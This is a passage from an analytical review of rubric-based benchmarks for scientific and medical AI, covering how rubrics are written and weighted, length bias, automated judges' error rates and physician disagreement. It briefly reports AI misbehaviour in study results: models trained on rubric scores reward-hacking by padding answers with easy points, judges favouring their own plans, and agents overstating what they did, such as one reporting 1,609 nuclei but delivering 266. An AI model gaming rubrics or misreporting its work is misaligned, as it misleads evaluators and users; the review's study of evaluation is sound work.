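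Some criticisms had no matching criterion. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which would be hard to turn into a yes-or-no criterion. In other cases the judge applied a relevant criterion too generously. The scientist who wrote the paper on metal atoms objected that a follow-up summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this, and the judge passed both because the follow-up compared its method with many others, although the scientist's objection was that these comparisons explained nothing.

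Lee and colleagues conclude that their rubrics reliably check necessary conditions, but that judging scientific merit still requires an expert. The figures support the second claim better than the first. The scientists who commented on the papers had also set the conditions, so the perfect agreement on the first question shows that they were consistent with themselves. Another plasma physicist might have set different conditions.

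The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the rubrics miss, but not faults that the rubrics catch and the scientists would not mind. Because no submission passed, there is no evidence of how a good paper would score on the rubrics.

Finally, the check treats every criticism as correct. Its method comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which scientists assessed reviews of papers one criticism at a time and rated a criticism's significance only if they had first judged it correct. The check leaves out that first judgement, so a mistaken criticism counts as much as one that identifies a fatal flaw.

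Comparing rubric scores with results that a program can check tests a rubric more strictly than comparing them with a scientist's comments. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores with program-checked results for the same analyses. Of the tenth of analyses with the highest rubric scores, only 34.2% reached the correct result, and in the middle of the range a higher rubric score did not reliably mean a higher pass rate. Rubric scores also differed between models when the researchers controlled for the task and the result, so they may partly reflect a model's style. Some failed analyses may be valid alternatives, but according to the paper, only an expert audit could establish this.

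### The same hypotheses under two rubrics

A response can also lose marks for omitting something the question never asked for. *OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 6,077 questions about figures from cell biology papers, and the most demanding ones ask for a hypothesis. The rubric for these covers correctness of judgement, quality of argument and weighing of evidence. To score well, a response has to discuss rival explanations and the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.04 out of 5 for judgement, but only 1.92 for argument and 1.67 for weighing evidence.

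Li and colleagues suspected that the rubric did not fit the task and ran a small pilot. They picked 24 hypothesis questions by a fixed rule before looking at any scores, and took three models' existing responses, 72 in all. Two annotators with PhD-level training in cell biology graded the responses with a version of the original critique rubric and with a new proposal rubric. The new rubric's criteria are whether a hypothesis fits the observations, is scientifically plausible and is specific enough to be proved wrong. Unrequested arguments earn no credit.

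The pilot measures agreement with weighted kappa. Ordinary kappa treats any two different grades as a complete disagreement, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. The weighted version used here squares the difference between the grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the graders) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference between two graders' marks, so a difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of four points as 16. It then compares the average squared difference with the average expected if the two graders' marks were paired at random. If the actual average is 0.5 and random pairing would give 2, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

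On the 56 responses with valid grades under both rubrics, weighted kappa was 0.46 for the critique rubric and 0.77 for the proposal rubric. Disagreement was therefore 54% of the level expected by chance with the critique rubric and 23% with the proposal rubric. The 95% interval for the increase in kappa is 0.13 to 0.47, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

Most of the disagreement apparently arose because one annotator was much stricter than the other about missing arguments. With the critique rubric, their average marks for GPT-5.6 Sol were roughly 4.0 and 3.1, calculated by subtracting the reported differences from the proposal rubric marks. With the proposal rubric, which drops the requirement about missing arguments, the averages were 4.75 and 4.83.

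The pilot is small, but it is enough to show that scores depend heavily on the rubric, since both annotators gave the strongest model higher marks under the proposal rubric, by 0.8 and 1.75 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 2.76 on the benchmark's hypothesis questions therefore doesn't mean that it is bad at proposing hypotheses. But the pilot doesn't establish that the proposal rubric is the better measure. That rubric could hardly distinguish a model that already scores about 4.8 from a stronger one, because the score can barely go any higher.

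The pilot is weaker evidence about agreement between specialists in general, because its interval accounts for variation in which papers were sampled but not in who annotated them. In the benchmark's larger validation, weighted kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 across pairs of the three people compared. The paper also says the pilot's scoring ran "at temperature 0", a setting for language models. This may be a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about how the annotators worked.

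The order of the three models stayed the same on the 17 questions with complete grades. This is not very informative, since their averages on the whole benchmark were far apart (3.28, 2.33 and 1.86) and almost any sensible rubric would produce that order.

In a similar case from medicine, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models real laboratory reports to interpret. The models averaged 0.37 on criteria for applying medical evidence to the patient, but 0.17 on criteria that required them to state the relevant rule and name a source for it. Every model scored lower on the second set. A doctor who used the right rule without citing the guideline would also lose those points, so the lower score is poor evidence that the models did not know the rule.

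### Rubrics by different authors

The most direct way to test how much a score depends on who wrote the rubric would be to have several specialists independently write rubrics for the same task, and then to grade the same responses with each rubric. No one seems to have published such an experiment for scientific tasks. In the closest studies, experts review each other's rubrics or language models write the rubrics.

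For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, one expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed every criterion. The reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that few criteria are wrong, but reviewers may agree with criteria they would not have thought of themselves. A second biologist might approve all three criteria for the EcoRI item, yet have written one about the age of the enzyme instead of the one about the control sample.

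*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of authorship, though on programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently wrote three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, using the same instructions. A judge then graded four proposed code changes five times with each rubric. Each rubric had about ten criteria, but scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020).

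Averaged over tasks, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling good code from bad. A good change outscored a bad one 84% of the time with two of the sets and 82% with the third. On single tasks the sets often differed, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.74. A large benchmark can therefore give a stable average even if its individual rubrics are partly arbitrary, but scores on 15 research problems or 24 hypotheses depend more on each rubric. Specialists with different training would probably differ from each other more than one model differs from itself, so the fourfold ratio may well be too low for them.

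*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) used several language models as evaluators. When each wrote its own rubric, their scores hardly agreed. Having them all use the same five dimensions produced the largest rise in agreement, while giving them one complete rubric helped one model slightly and hurt another. Much of the agreement between graders therefore comes from scoring on the same dimensions. This may also be true of the OmniVCBench pilot, whose annotators agreed well when using the proposal rubric but might not have chosen its three dimensions themselves.

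Judges also depend largely on the rubric to tell answers apart. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) includes six questions whose sources came without a rubric, and the judges gave nearly every answer to these questions about the same mark.

Evidence on whether experts write better rubrics than models is mixed. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picking the better of two responses were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with its own. The comparison may favour the human rubrics if their writers shared the views of those who decided which response was better.

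*FinAutoRubric* (2026) found the opposite for 45 questions in finance. Three experienced analysts compared expert rubrics with generated ones without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones. The analysts worked in-house, and their preference does not show that the generated rubrics grade more accurately. But some of the expert rubrics contained confirmed errors, so expert authorship does not guarantee quality. The generation method also matters, because FinAutoRubric had guidance from experts.

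### New weights, mostly the same ranking

Researchers have tested the effect of weights more directly than that of authorship, and changing the weights usually has little effect on the order of models. *ReFigBench* compared ten combinations of model and software under its twelve sets of weights, and the rank correlation with the original order never fell below 0.95. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) normally gives equal weight to automatic checks and to a rubric for reasoning. Raising the rubric's share to as much as 75% moved the average score of each of three agents by less than 1.5 points and left their order unchanged. Neither study covers laboratory science, and the unchanged order in the second is weak evidence because three agents have only six possible orders.

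One reason for this stability may be that many criteria do not separate the responses. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study with rubrics from the legal AI company Harvey, people graded outputs of different quality, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. If vₐ and v_b record whether responses A and B meet a criterion worth p points, the difference between their totals is

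Σ p(vₐ − v_b)

A tied criterion adds nothing to this sum, whatever its weight. With the same share of ties, only about six of the 25 criteria in a rubric would decide which of two responses scores higher.

A stable ranking is therefore not strong evidence that the weights are right. If the few criteria that decide between two responses concern minor matters, the worse response can win under many sets of weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives two examples with equal weights. In one, several criteria about style outweigh the only one about factual correctness. In the other, overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation more than once. The ranking of models can also stay stable while results on single tasks change a lot. On the LifeSciBench task about cervical cancer, for example, a different weighting could reverse the order of two responses.

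### Credit for length and for long lists

Under a rubric without penalties, a model that cannot identify why the EcoRI digest failed has the best chance of scoring well if it lists every cause it can generate. Longer responses should therefore tend to score higher, and several studies have tested this.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of response length by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed responses to 406 clinical questions. The median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length. Because each model answered the same questions at each length, the increase in scores can't be due to better models writing more. Part of the increase may be deserved, since a detailed response can include more of the facts a doctor would want.

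*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency without instructing models to write more. On real medical questions, a response twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, and up to three places higher in longer conversations. These figures compare responses to the same question ranked by the same judge, and adjust for which model wrote them, but they do not show whether the longer responses were better.

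*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes criteria that reward including something, such as the temperature, from those that reward leaving something out, such as an unsupported claim. As a model trained on rubric scores, its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer responses met more criteria of the first type, but length had almost no relation to success on the second. Criteria of the first type are a plausible cause of the growth, although the paper doesn't claim this. They may also make responses less accurate, because each added claim may be wrong.

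In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a model on summed rubric points made its medical advice worse by physicians' criteria. The trained model wrote four times as much as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. But length alone does not explain the decline, because cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve their score on the physicians' criteria. The extra text was partly a result of the model learning to collect easy points.

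In the OmniVCBench pilot, adding rhetoric to a hypothesis raised its mark by at most 0.25 points under the proposal rubric, while adding a false observation lowered it by one or two points. Both results are desirable, although the test used only four questions.

Some benchmark makers deduct points for long responses. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks, subtracts 0.0000294 for every character beyond 2,000, so a response of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tested on this benchmark and reports that its responses averaged 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters, 0.68 between 2,000 and 3,000, and 0.71 between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest responses left out content that the rubrics required. The system's developers then told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut the average length from 4,383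 characters to 2,789.

The penalty shortens responses, but it deducts as much for a necessary warning as for padding. A criterion that deducts points for a wrong cause is more precise, though the specialist has to foresee the wrong causes. PRBench allows such criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. For the EcoRI item, it is simpler to ask for only one important error, as LABBench2 does, so that a model has to choose between the temperature and the buffer.

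## How automated judges apply the experts' criteria

To score a response with a rubric, a grader must check it against every criterion for that task. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria, so grading one response per task from each of its five models takes 95,100 judgements. At a minute each, a specialist would need almost 1,600 hours. Most rubric benchmarks therefore use an automated judge, whose mistakes affect the score.

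### From a criterion to a verdict

To grade a response with the EcoRI rubric, a program sends the judge the question, the response and the first criterion, which requires the response to name the temperature as the cause. The judge returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. The program repeats this for the other two criteria, then adds up the points to get the normalised score. In LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues also have the grader evaluate each criterion independently.

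Errors can occur at every step. The judge may lack evidence, for example if the response refers to a gel image that the program did not send to the judge. It may read a criterion too loosely and accept "the conditions were too harsh" as naming the temperature. It may also accept a claim without support, for example by giving credit for a control that the response mentions but never describes. If the judge cannot decide, the benchmark's makers have to choose whether to count the criterion as failed or leave it out of the score.

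*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) describes its automated judge in unusual detail. In the benchmark, AI agents carry out 16 image analyses from published biological studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. A program compares each agent's output files with the study's results to produce an outcome score between 0 and 1. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gives a separate process score for how the agent went about the analysis.

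The process rubric has 105 yes-or-no criteria, and 49 to 75 of them apply to any one run. The judge receives two criteria at a time, together with the task instruction, up to eight of the agent's figures, and up to 60,000 characters of code, reports and logs. The program cuts each script after 12,000 characters, so the judge may not receive steps near the end of a long script. The judge marks each criterion pass, fail or unknown, gives a reason and lists the files it relied on. Critical criteria count three points, major ones two and minor ones one. The process score is the share of available points that the run earns, excluding criteria marked unknown.

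Pan and colleagues also tested the judge on dummy submissions that contained a report describing a complete analysis but no code, figures or results. The judge found no evidence for any criterion, so it does not accept a description alone as proof. It is easier to mislead when real code accompanies the claims.

### What unequal error rates do to a score

To measure the judge's errors, a cell biologist on the team graded 20 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The runs covered six agents and all 16 tasks, and had 1,273 rubric items. The biologist skipped 188 of these (15%) because they did not apply or the files did not settle them, and the judge answered "unknown" on 20%. The two agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided (kappa 0.67). The judge passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, and failed 7% of those that the biologist passed.

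Let t be the share of criteria that a response truly meets, o the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes, and u the share of met criteria that it fails. Then

reported share = t(1 − u) + (1 − t)o

A response that truly meets half of the criteria would score 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.60, or 60% instead of 50%. The table gives the scores for other responses, with all criteria weighted equally.

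| Criteria truly met | Criteria the judge reports as met |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 79% | 79% |
| 100% | 93% |

The judge's errors raise the scores of bad responses a lot and lower those of very good ones slightly. The biologist passed 73% of the 922 items, which is close to the rate at which wrongly passed and wrongly failed items cancel out, so the judge's overall pass rate was only two points higher. This small difference would be a poor guide to how the judge treats weaker responses. The errors also shrink the differences between models by about a third, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.6.

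A pass threshold makes verdicts on individual responses less reliable. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria and a threshold of 70%, so a response must meet 18 to pass. If the judge's errors are independent, a response that truly meets 15 has a 31% chance of passing, and one that meets 18 has a 23% chance of failing.

Pan and colleagues ran two other judges on the same 20 runs. All three were about equally accurate, but they leaned in different directions.

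| Judge | Agreement with the biologist | Failed items it passed | Passed items it failed | Reported score for a true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% | 33% | 5% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 27% | 7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 23% | 10% | 56.5% |

The last column shows the results of the formula above. Replacing one judge with another could therefore move a model's score by more than seven points, even though the judges' agreement rates are almost the same. If a benchmark reports only agreement rates, readers cannot tell whether its scores are too high or too low.

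All these rates are calculated as if one biologist's verdicts were always correct. Some of the disagreements may come from the biologist's mistakes or from differences of opinion, and nobody can tell how many without knowing how often experts agree with each other.

### Which criteria the judge gets wrong

The judge's reliability depended on what the criterion asked for.

| Kind of item | Agreement | Kappa | Failed items that the judge passed |
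|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the input | 98% | 0.87 | 21% |
| Statistical plotting | 88% | 0.75 | 9% |
| Quantification | 90% | 0.69 | 18% |
| Reporting to the user | 84% | 0.61 | 12% |
| Visualisation | 83% | 0.58 | 37% |
| Choice and use of tools | 77% | 0.47 | 50% |
| *All critical items* | 97% | 0.52 | 50% |
| *All major items* | 89% | 0.71 | 28% |
| *All minor items* | 79% | 0.57 | 26% |

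The judge did worst on the choice and use of tools. One such item is whether the agent estimated its settings from the images instead of using fixed defaults. The judge agreed with the biologist on this item in only a quarter of the runs, but agreed in every run on whether the final figure had a scale bar. Pan and colleagues think the judge tends to give credit for the agent's account of what it did. An agent can easily write that it tuned a threshold, but checking this requires tracing the threshold's value through the code.

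The 97% agreement on critical items is only slightly above the 96% that a judge would have reached by passing everything, because the biologist marked only eight of the 221 items as failed. Claude Sonnet 5 marked four of those eight as failed. With so few failures, the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.16 to 0.77.

Leaving out items that the judge could not decide also raises the score slightly, because agents fail these items more often than the others. The biologist could decide 163 of the items that the judge had marked "unknown", probably by opening files that the judge had not received, and marked 41% of them as failures, compared with 27% of the items that both decided. Counting all undecided items as failures would make the score unfairly low, because some agents work through a graphical interface and leave little code behind.

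For whole runs, the judge's process scores averaged only 0.02 higher than the biologist's, but the two sets of scores correlated only modestly (0.54). The judge is therefore more useful for estimating an average over many runs than for deciding whether a particular run was sound.

### Sound process, wrong result

In BIABench, even an automated judge that matched the biologist's scores exactly would have given high process scores to some runs with wrong results. Five of the 20 runs had outcome scores below 0.1, meaning their results were almost entirely wrong, but the biologist gave them process scores of 0.74 to 0.82. Across all 20 runs, the correlation between the biologist's process scores and the outcome scores was −0.03 (95% interval −0.48 to 0.31).

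Pan and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to count bright spots of a cancer-related protein in cell nuclei. An agent running in Codex used a standard method and documented it well, and the judge gave it a process score of 0.87. But in cells with the unmutated protein, the agent found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus, while the reference analysis found 36. The agent had set its detection thresholds once and never compared the detected spots with the images. Another agent on the same task reported 1,609 nuclei but delivered a table with only 266, and the judge gave that run 0.71.

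The weights did little to distinguish good runs from bad ones, because runs passed nearly all the heavily weighted items. Under the biologist's grading, runs failed 4% of critical items, 31% of major ones and 44% of minor ones. Critical items carried 38% of the weight but accounted for only 6% of the lost points. Minor items, such as a draft figure legend or a colour bar, accounted for 37%. Pan and colleagues tried scoring only the critical items or only the task-specific ones, and also tried giving more weight to the major items on method that runs failed most often. None of these scores had a correlation above 0.08 with the outcome.

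A process score can indicate whether a result is right only if wrong analyses fail its criteria more often than right ones do. Benchmark makers can check this before finalising the rubric by grading runs whose outcomes they already know. The failures above suggest some criteria to test, such as whether the table has as many nuclei as the report and whether the agent corrected its thresholds after looking at the detected spots. But even sensible criteria may not separate right analyses from wrong ones, since the BIABench rubric already included a criterion on whether the agent had missed obvious bright spots.

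Outcome scores depended much more on the task than on the agent, so a careful analysis of a hard task could easily score lower than a careless analysis of an easy one. The weak correlation therefore does not prove that process criteria are useless. Comparing runs of the same task would be a fairer test. Process scores are also useful in themselves, because a colleague can more easily correct a wrong analysis when it is well documented.

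### Three judges, one set of criteria

The judges in BIABench gave similar scores, but automated judges sometimes differ. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubric scores as the reward. They then had three judges grade plans from many models, using ten criteria per plan. A language model had extracted the criteria from published papers, but machine-learning experts rated 84% of those in their field as at least necessary for a good plan.

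The table gives the percentage of criteria that each judge marked as satisfied for plans based on recent preprints in eight subjects, from physics to economics.

| Plans written by | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.2 | 41.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 43.9 | 25.0 |
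| Qwen3-30B | 24.1 | 37.5 | 20.4 |

In every row, the score Gemini gave is between 1.5 and 2 times the score Claude gave, although both judged the same plans with the same criteria and instructions. Saying that a model satisfies 40% of the criteria therefore means little without saying which model was the judge.

The ranking was more stable than the scores, since all three judges put GPT-5's plans first. However, Claude ranked its own plans above Gemini's, Gemini ranked its own above Claude's, and GPT-5 scored the two equally. GPT-5 also gave its own plans a lead of almost 18 points over the runner-up, while the other judges gave them a lead of seven or eight. This pattern would be expected if judges were biased towards their own plans, but it is not consistent, because all three ranked Claude's plans above Gemini's on medical topics. Goel and colleagues average the three judges' scores,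 which reduces any such bias but does not remove it.

These judges were also much stricter than people, unlike those in BIABench. They agreed with machine-learning experts on 89% to 98% of the criteria the experts considered violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those the experts considered satisfied. The experts considered about 80% of the criteria satisfied for the trained model's plans, while the three judges' figures on the full set of machine-learning plans ranged from 23% to 41%.

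Much of this gap probably comes from different standards. The experts tended to count a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all. The judges had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific, well justified and cost-efficient, and fail the criterion if that part violated even one. The instructions to a judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Goel and colleagues found that smaller judges were too lenient until they had to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

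The judges agreed most on whether a plan covered everything a criterion mentioned, with a kappa of about 0.6. Kappa was only 0.2 to 0.35 on whether the plan had overlooked flaws or justified its choices. This fits the BIABench results, where the judge was good at checking for a scale bar and bad at assessing how an agent had chosen its settings.

### Showing the judge an expert's grading

One way to clarify unclear standards is to show the judge an example of a graded response. *XpertBench* (Xue Liu, Xin Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and engineering. Experts grade GPT-5's response to a task criterion by criterion, giving a reason for each verdict, and senior experts check their work. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the rubric and this graded response before grading another model's response to the same task.

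For the EcoRI item, the example might show that the biologist gave no points for "the conditions were too harsh" because it does not name the temperature. The judge could then treat similar wording in the next response the same way. But the example covers only the grading decisions needed for GPT-5's response, so it would be less helpful with a response that took a different approach.

To validate the method, *XpertBench* subtracts the rate at which the judge contradicts the experts from the rate at which it agrees with them. The result is 52 percentage points, which the paper describes as significantly better than judging without an example. If every case counts as either agreement or contradiction, the judge agrees with the experts in 76% of cases and contradicts them in 24%, which still leaves it far from interchangeable with an expert.

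The method reduces the savings from automated judging because experts must still grade one response for every task. For this reason, the main results cover only 245 of the benchmark's 1,346 tasks. Once experts have graded these examples, the judge can use them to grade responses from any number of models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, also took the test and came last of 14 models, with 38.2%, compared with 66.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Any preference for its own answers was too small to lift it out of last place. A judge can therefore be much weaker at the tasks than the models it grades, and so depend heavily on the experts' rubric and example to recognise a good answer.

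### Letting the judge write the criteria

Having the judge write its own rubric would be cheaper still, but this made Gemini's choices in *RubricBench* much less accurate. The same happened with other judges on the benchmark's 1,147 pairs of responses, about a quarter of which are on science and mathematics. The table shows how often three of the seven judges picked the response that people preferred.

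| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, some judges picked the better response less than half the time, because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The gap was barely smaller for the strongest models, so a better judge does not seem to make up for poor criteria.

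The machine-written rubrics missed much of what people considered essential. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Unmatched criteria can still be valid, but some were clearly wrong. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that had assumed 3%. A machine-written rubric could make the same mistake on a biology question that gives too little data to support a conclusion.

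Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o mini, which was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two human criteria per task to 85.3% with eight.

Judges also made mistakes with good human rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response did not meet this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both responses met every criterion, and the judge decided between them based on something that was not in the rubric. Mistakes like these are possible because the judge makes the final choice itself. If it rules on each criterion separately and a program adds up the points, as in the EcoRI example, it can still misjudge a criterion, but it cannot excuse a missing requirement just because the rest of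 the response reads well.

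## How far specialists agree when they grade

The error rates of BIABench's automated judge depend on the verdicts of a single biologist. If specialists often disagree, no judge can match all of them, and a model's score depends on who graded it.

### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Suppose two biologists check 100 responses to the EcoRI item to see whether each names the temperature as the cause. Both mark the criterion as met for 70 responses and as not met for 10. They disagree on the other 20, with each biologist passing 10 that the other fails. Their raw agreement is 80%.

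Each biologist passed 80 responses. If they had handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa removes this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Now suppose only half of the responses are good, so the biologists both pass 40, both fail 40 and disagree on 20. Raw agreement is still 80%, but expected agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.6.

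Real data show the same effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked most answers wrong without reading them would also have agreed often.

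Kappa can be misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers checking for invented content gave the same verdict on 74% of answers, yet kappa was negative because almost every answer was free of invention, which left little room for agreement above chance. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). It is therefore best to report raw agreement and the pass rate alongside kappa.

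### Splitting the variation into parts

Agreement rates don't show why graders differ. An analysis of variance components can help explain this by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. If two biologists score the same four responses out of ten, for example, some of the variation may come from differences in quality between the responses, and some from one biologist grading more strictly than the other.

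| Response | Biologist A | Biologist B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The squared distances of the eight scores from the overall average of 5 add up to 52. Differences between the responses account for 40 of this (77%), and A's greater leniency accounts for 8 (15%). The remaining 4 (8%), called the residual, arises because A's scores were usually two points higher than B's, but were four points higher on response 1 and the same on response 2. Published analyses estimate variances with a statistical model instead of adding up squares, but the shares mean much the same.

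If an analyst left out the responses as a source of variation, 15% would still be attributed to the biologists, but the residual would grow to 85%, and most of it would be differences in quality that both biologists had noticed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), an analysis of essay marking, avoids this error by using separate components for the writer, the task, the rater and each combination of them.

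### 60,896 verdicts on medical answers

HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations in which physicians check language models' responses against yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one response in one conversation, checked against one criterion. HealthBench has 34 shared criteria, so each applies to hundreds of cases, whereas every LifeSciBench task has its own rubric.

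The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, nearly every disagreement was one physician against another.

Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each verdict as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion and a residual. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation, the criterion for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore explain very little of the variation. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

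They then looked for anything that would predict which cases physicians disagreed on:

- Which criterion applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method.
- No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably from each other.
- HealthBench's own labels for topic and type of criterion reduced the residual by about 0.1%.
- Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more disagreement, but a model that included this wording and two measures of length explained just 1.2% of the variation.
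- A model using features such as length ranked a contested case above an uncontested one 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

The quality of the response was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the average pass rate was above 94%, but on 38.5% where it was below half. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since physicians who pass nearly everything have few chances to disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas calculated quality without the case in question, quality still explained about 3% of the variation. They conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagree on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, suggests what a borderline response looks like. Some of its worst disagreement involved plausible answers that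 left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit, so physicians could differ on whether the answer included it.

### How much of the residual is noise

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as noise from physicians' individual reactions to particular cases and their inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But their model has no term for the case, so if two physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the responses goes into the residual, as in the four-response example without the response term.

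The study gives no chance-corrected figure for agreement, but its published rates allow a rough estimate. If two physicians each passed 77% of cases independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of them. They disagreed on 22.5%, so chance-corrected agreement is about 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36. The residual variation could be pure noise only if the criterion alone produced all of this agreement, but the criterion accounts for only 15.8% of the variation.

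The estimate also suggests how the residual divides. Chance-corrected agreement is roughly the share of the variation that two physicians grading the same case have in common. That share is about 36% and includes the 16% due to the criterion, which leaves about 20% for differences between cases that both physicians noticed.

| Source of variation | Published share | Rough share with cases separated |
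|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that both physicians noticed | part of the residual | about 20% |
| Disagreement about particular cases | part of the residual | about 62% |

About a quarter of the residual is therefore real variation in the responses, and the other three-quarters is disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas are right that disagreement dominates, though its share is smaller than the 81.8% figure suggests. The estimate assumes that all physicians have the same pass rate and treats every case as if it had two graders, so the second decimal place of 0.36 means little.

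Some of the remaining 62% may also reflect steady differences of opinion rather than noise. A physician may fail a response for a reason that she would give again next week but that a colleague would consistently reject. No physician in the data graded the same case twice, so these differences can't be separated from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remaining variation, but medical conversations may differ from biopsies.

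HealthBench's automated judge, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709, a measure that averages how well it identifies met and unmet criteria. Physicians' agreement with each other on the same measure ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. A better judge could hardly score much higher, because it would still be compared with physicians who disagree with each other.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

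The most practical finding concerns 8,526 cases for which physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

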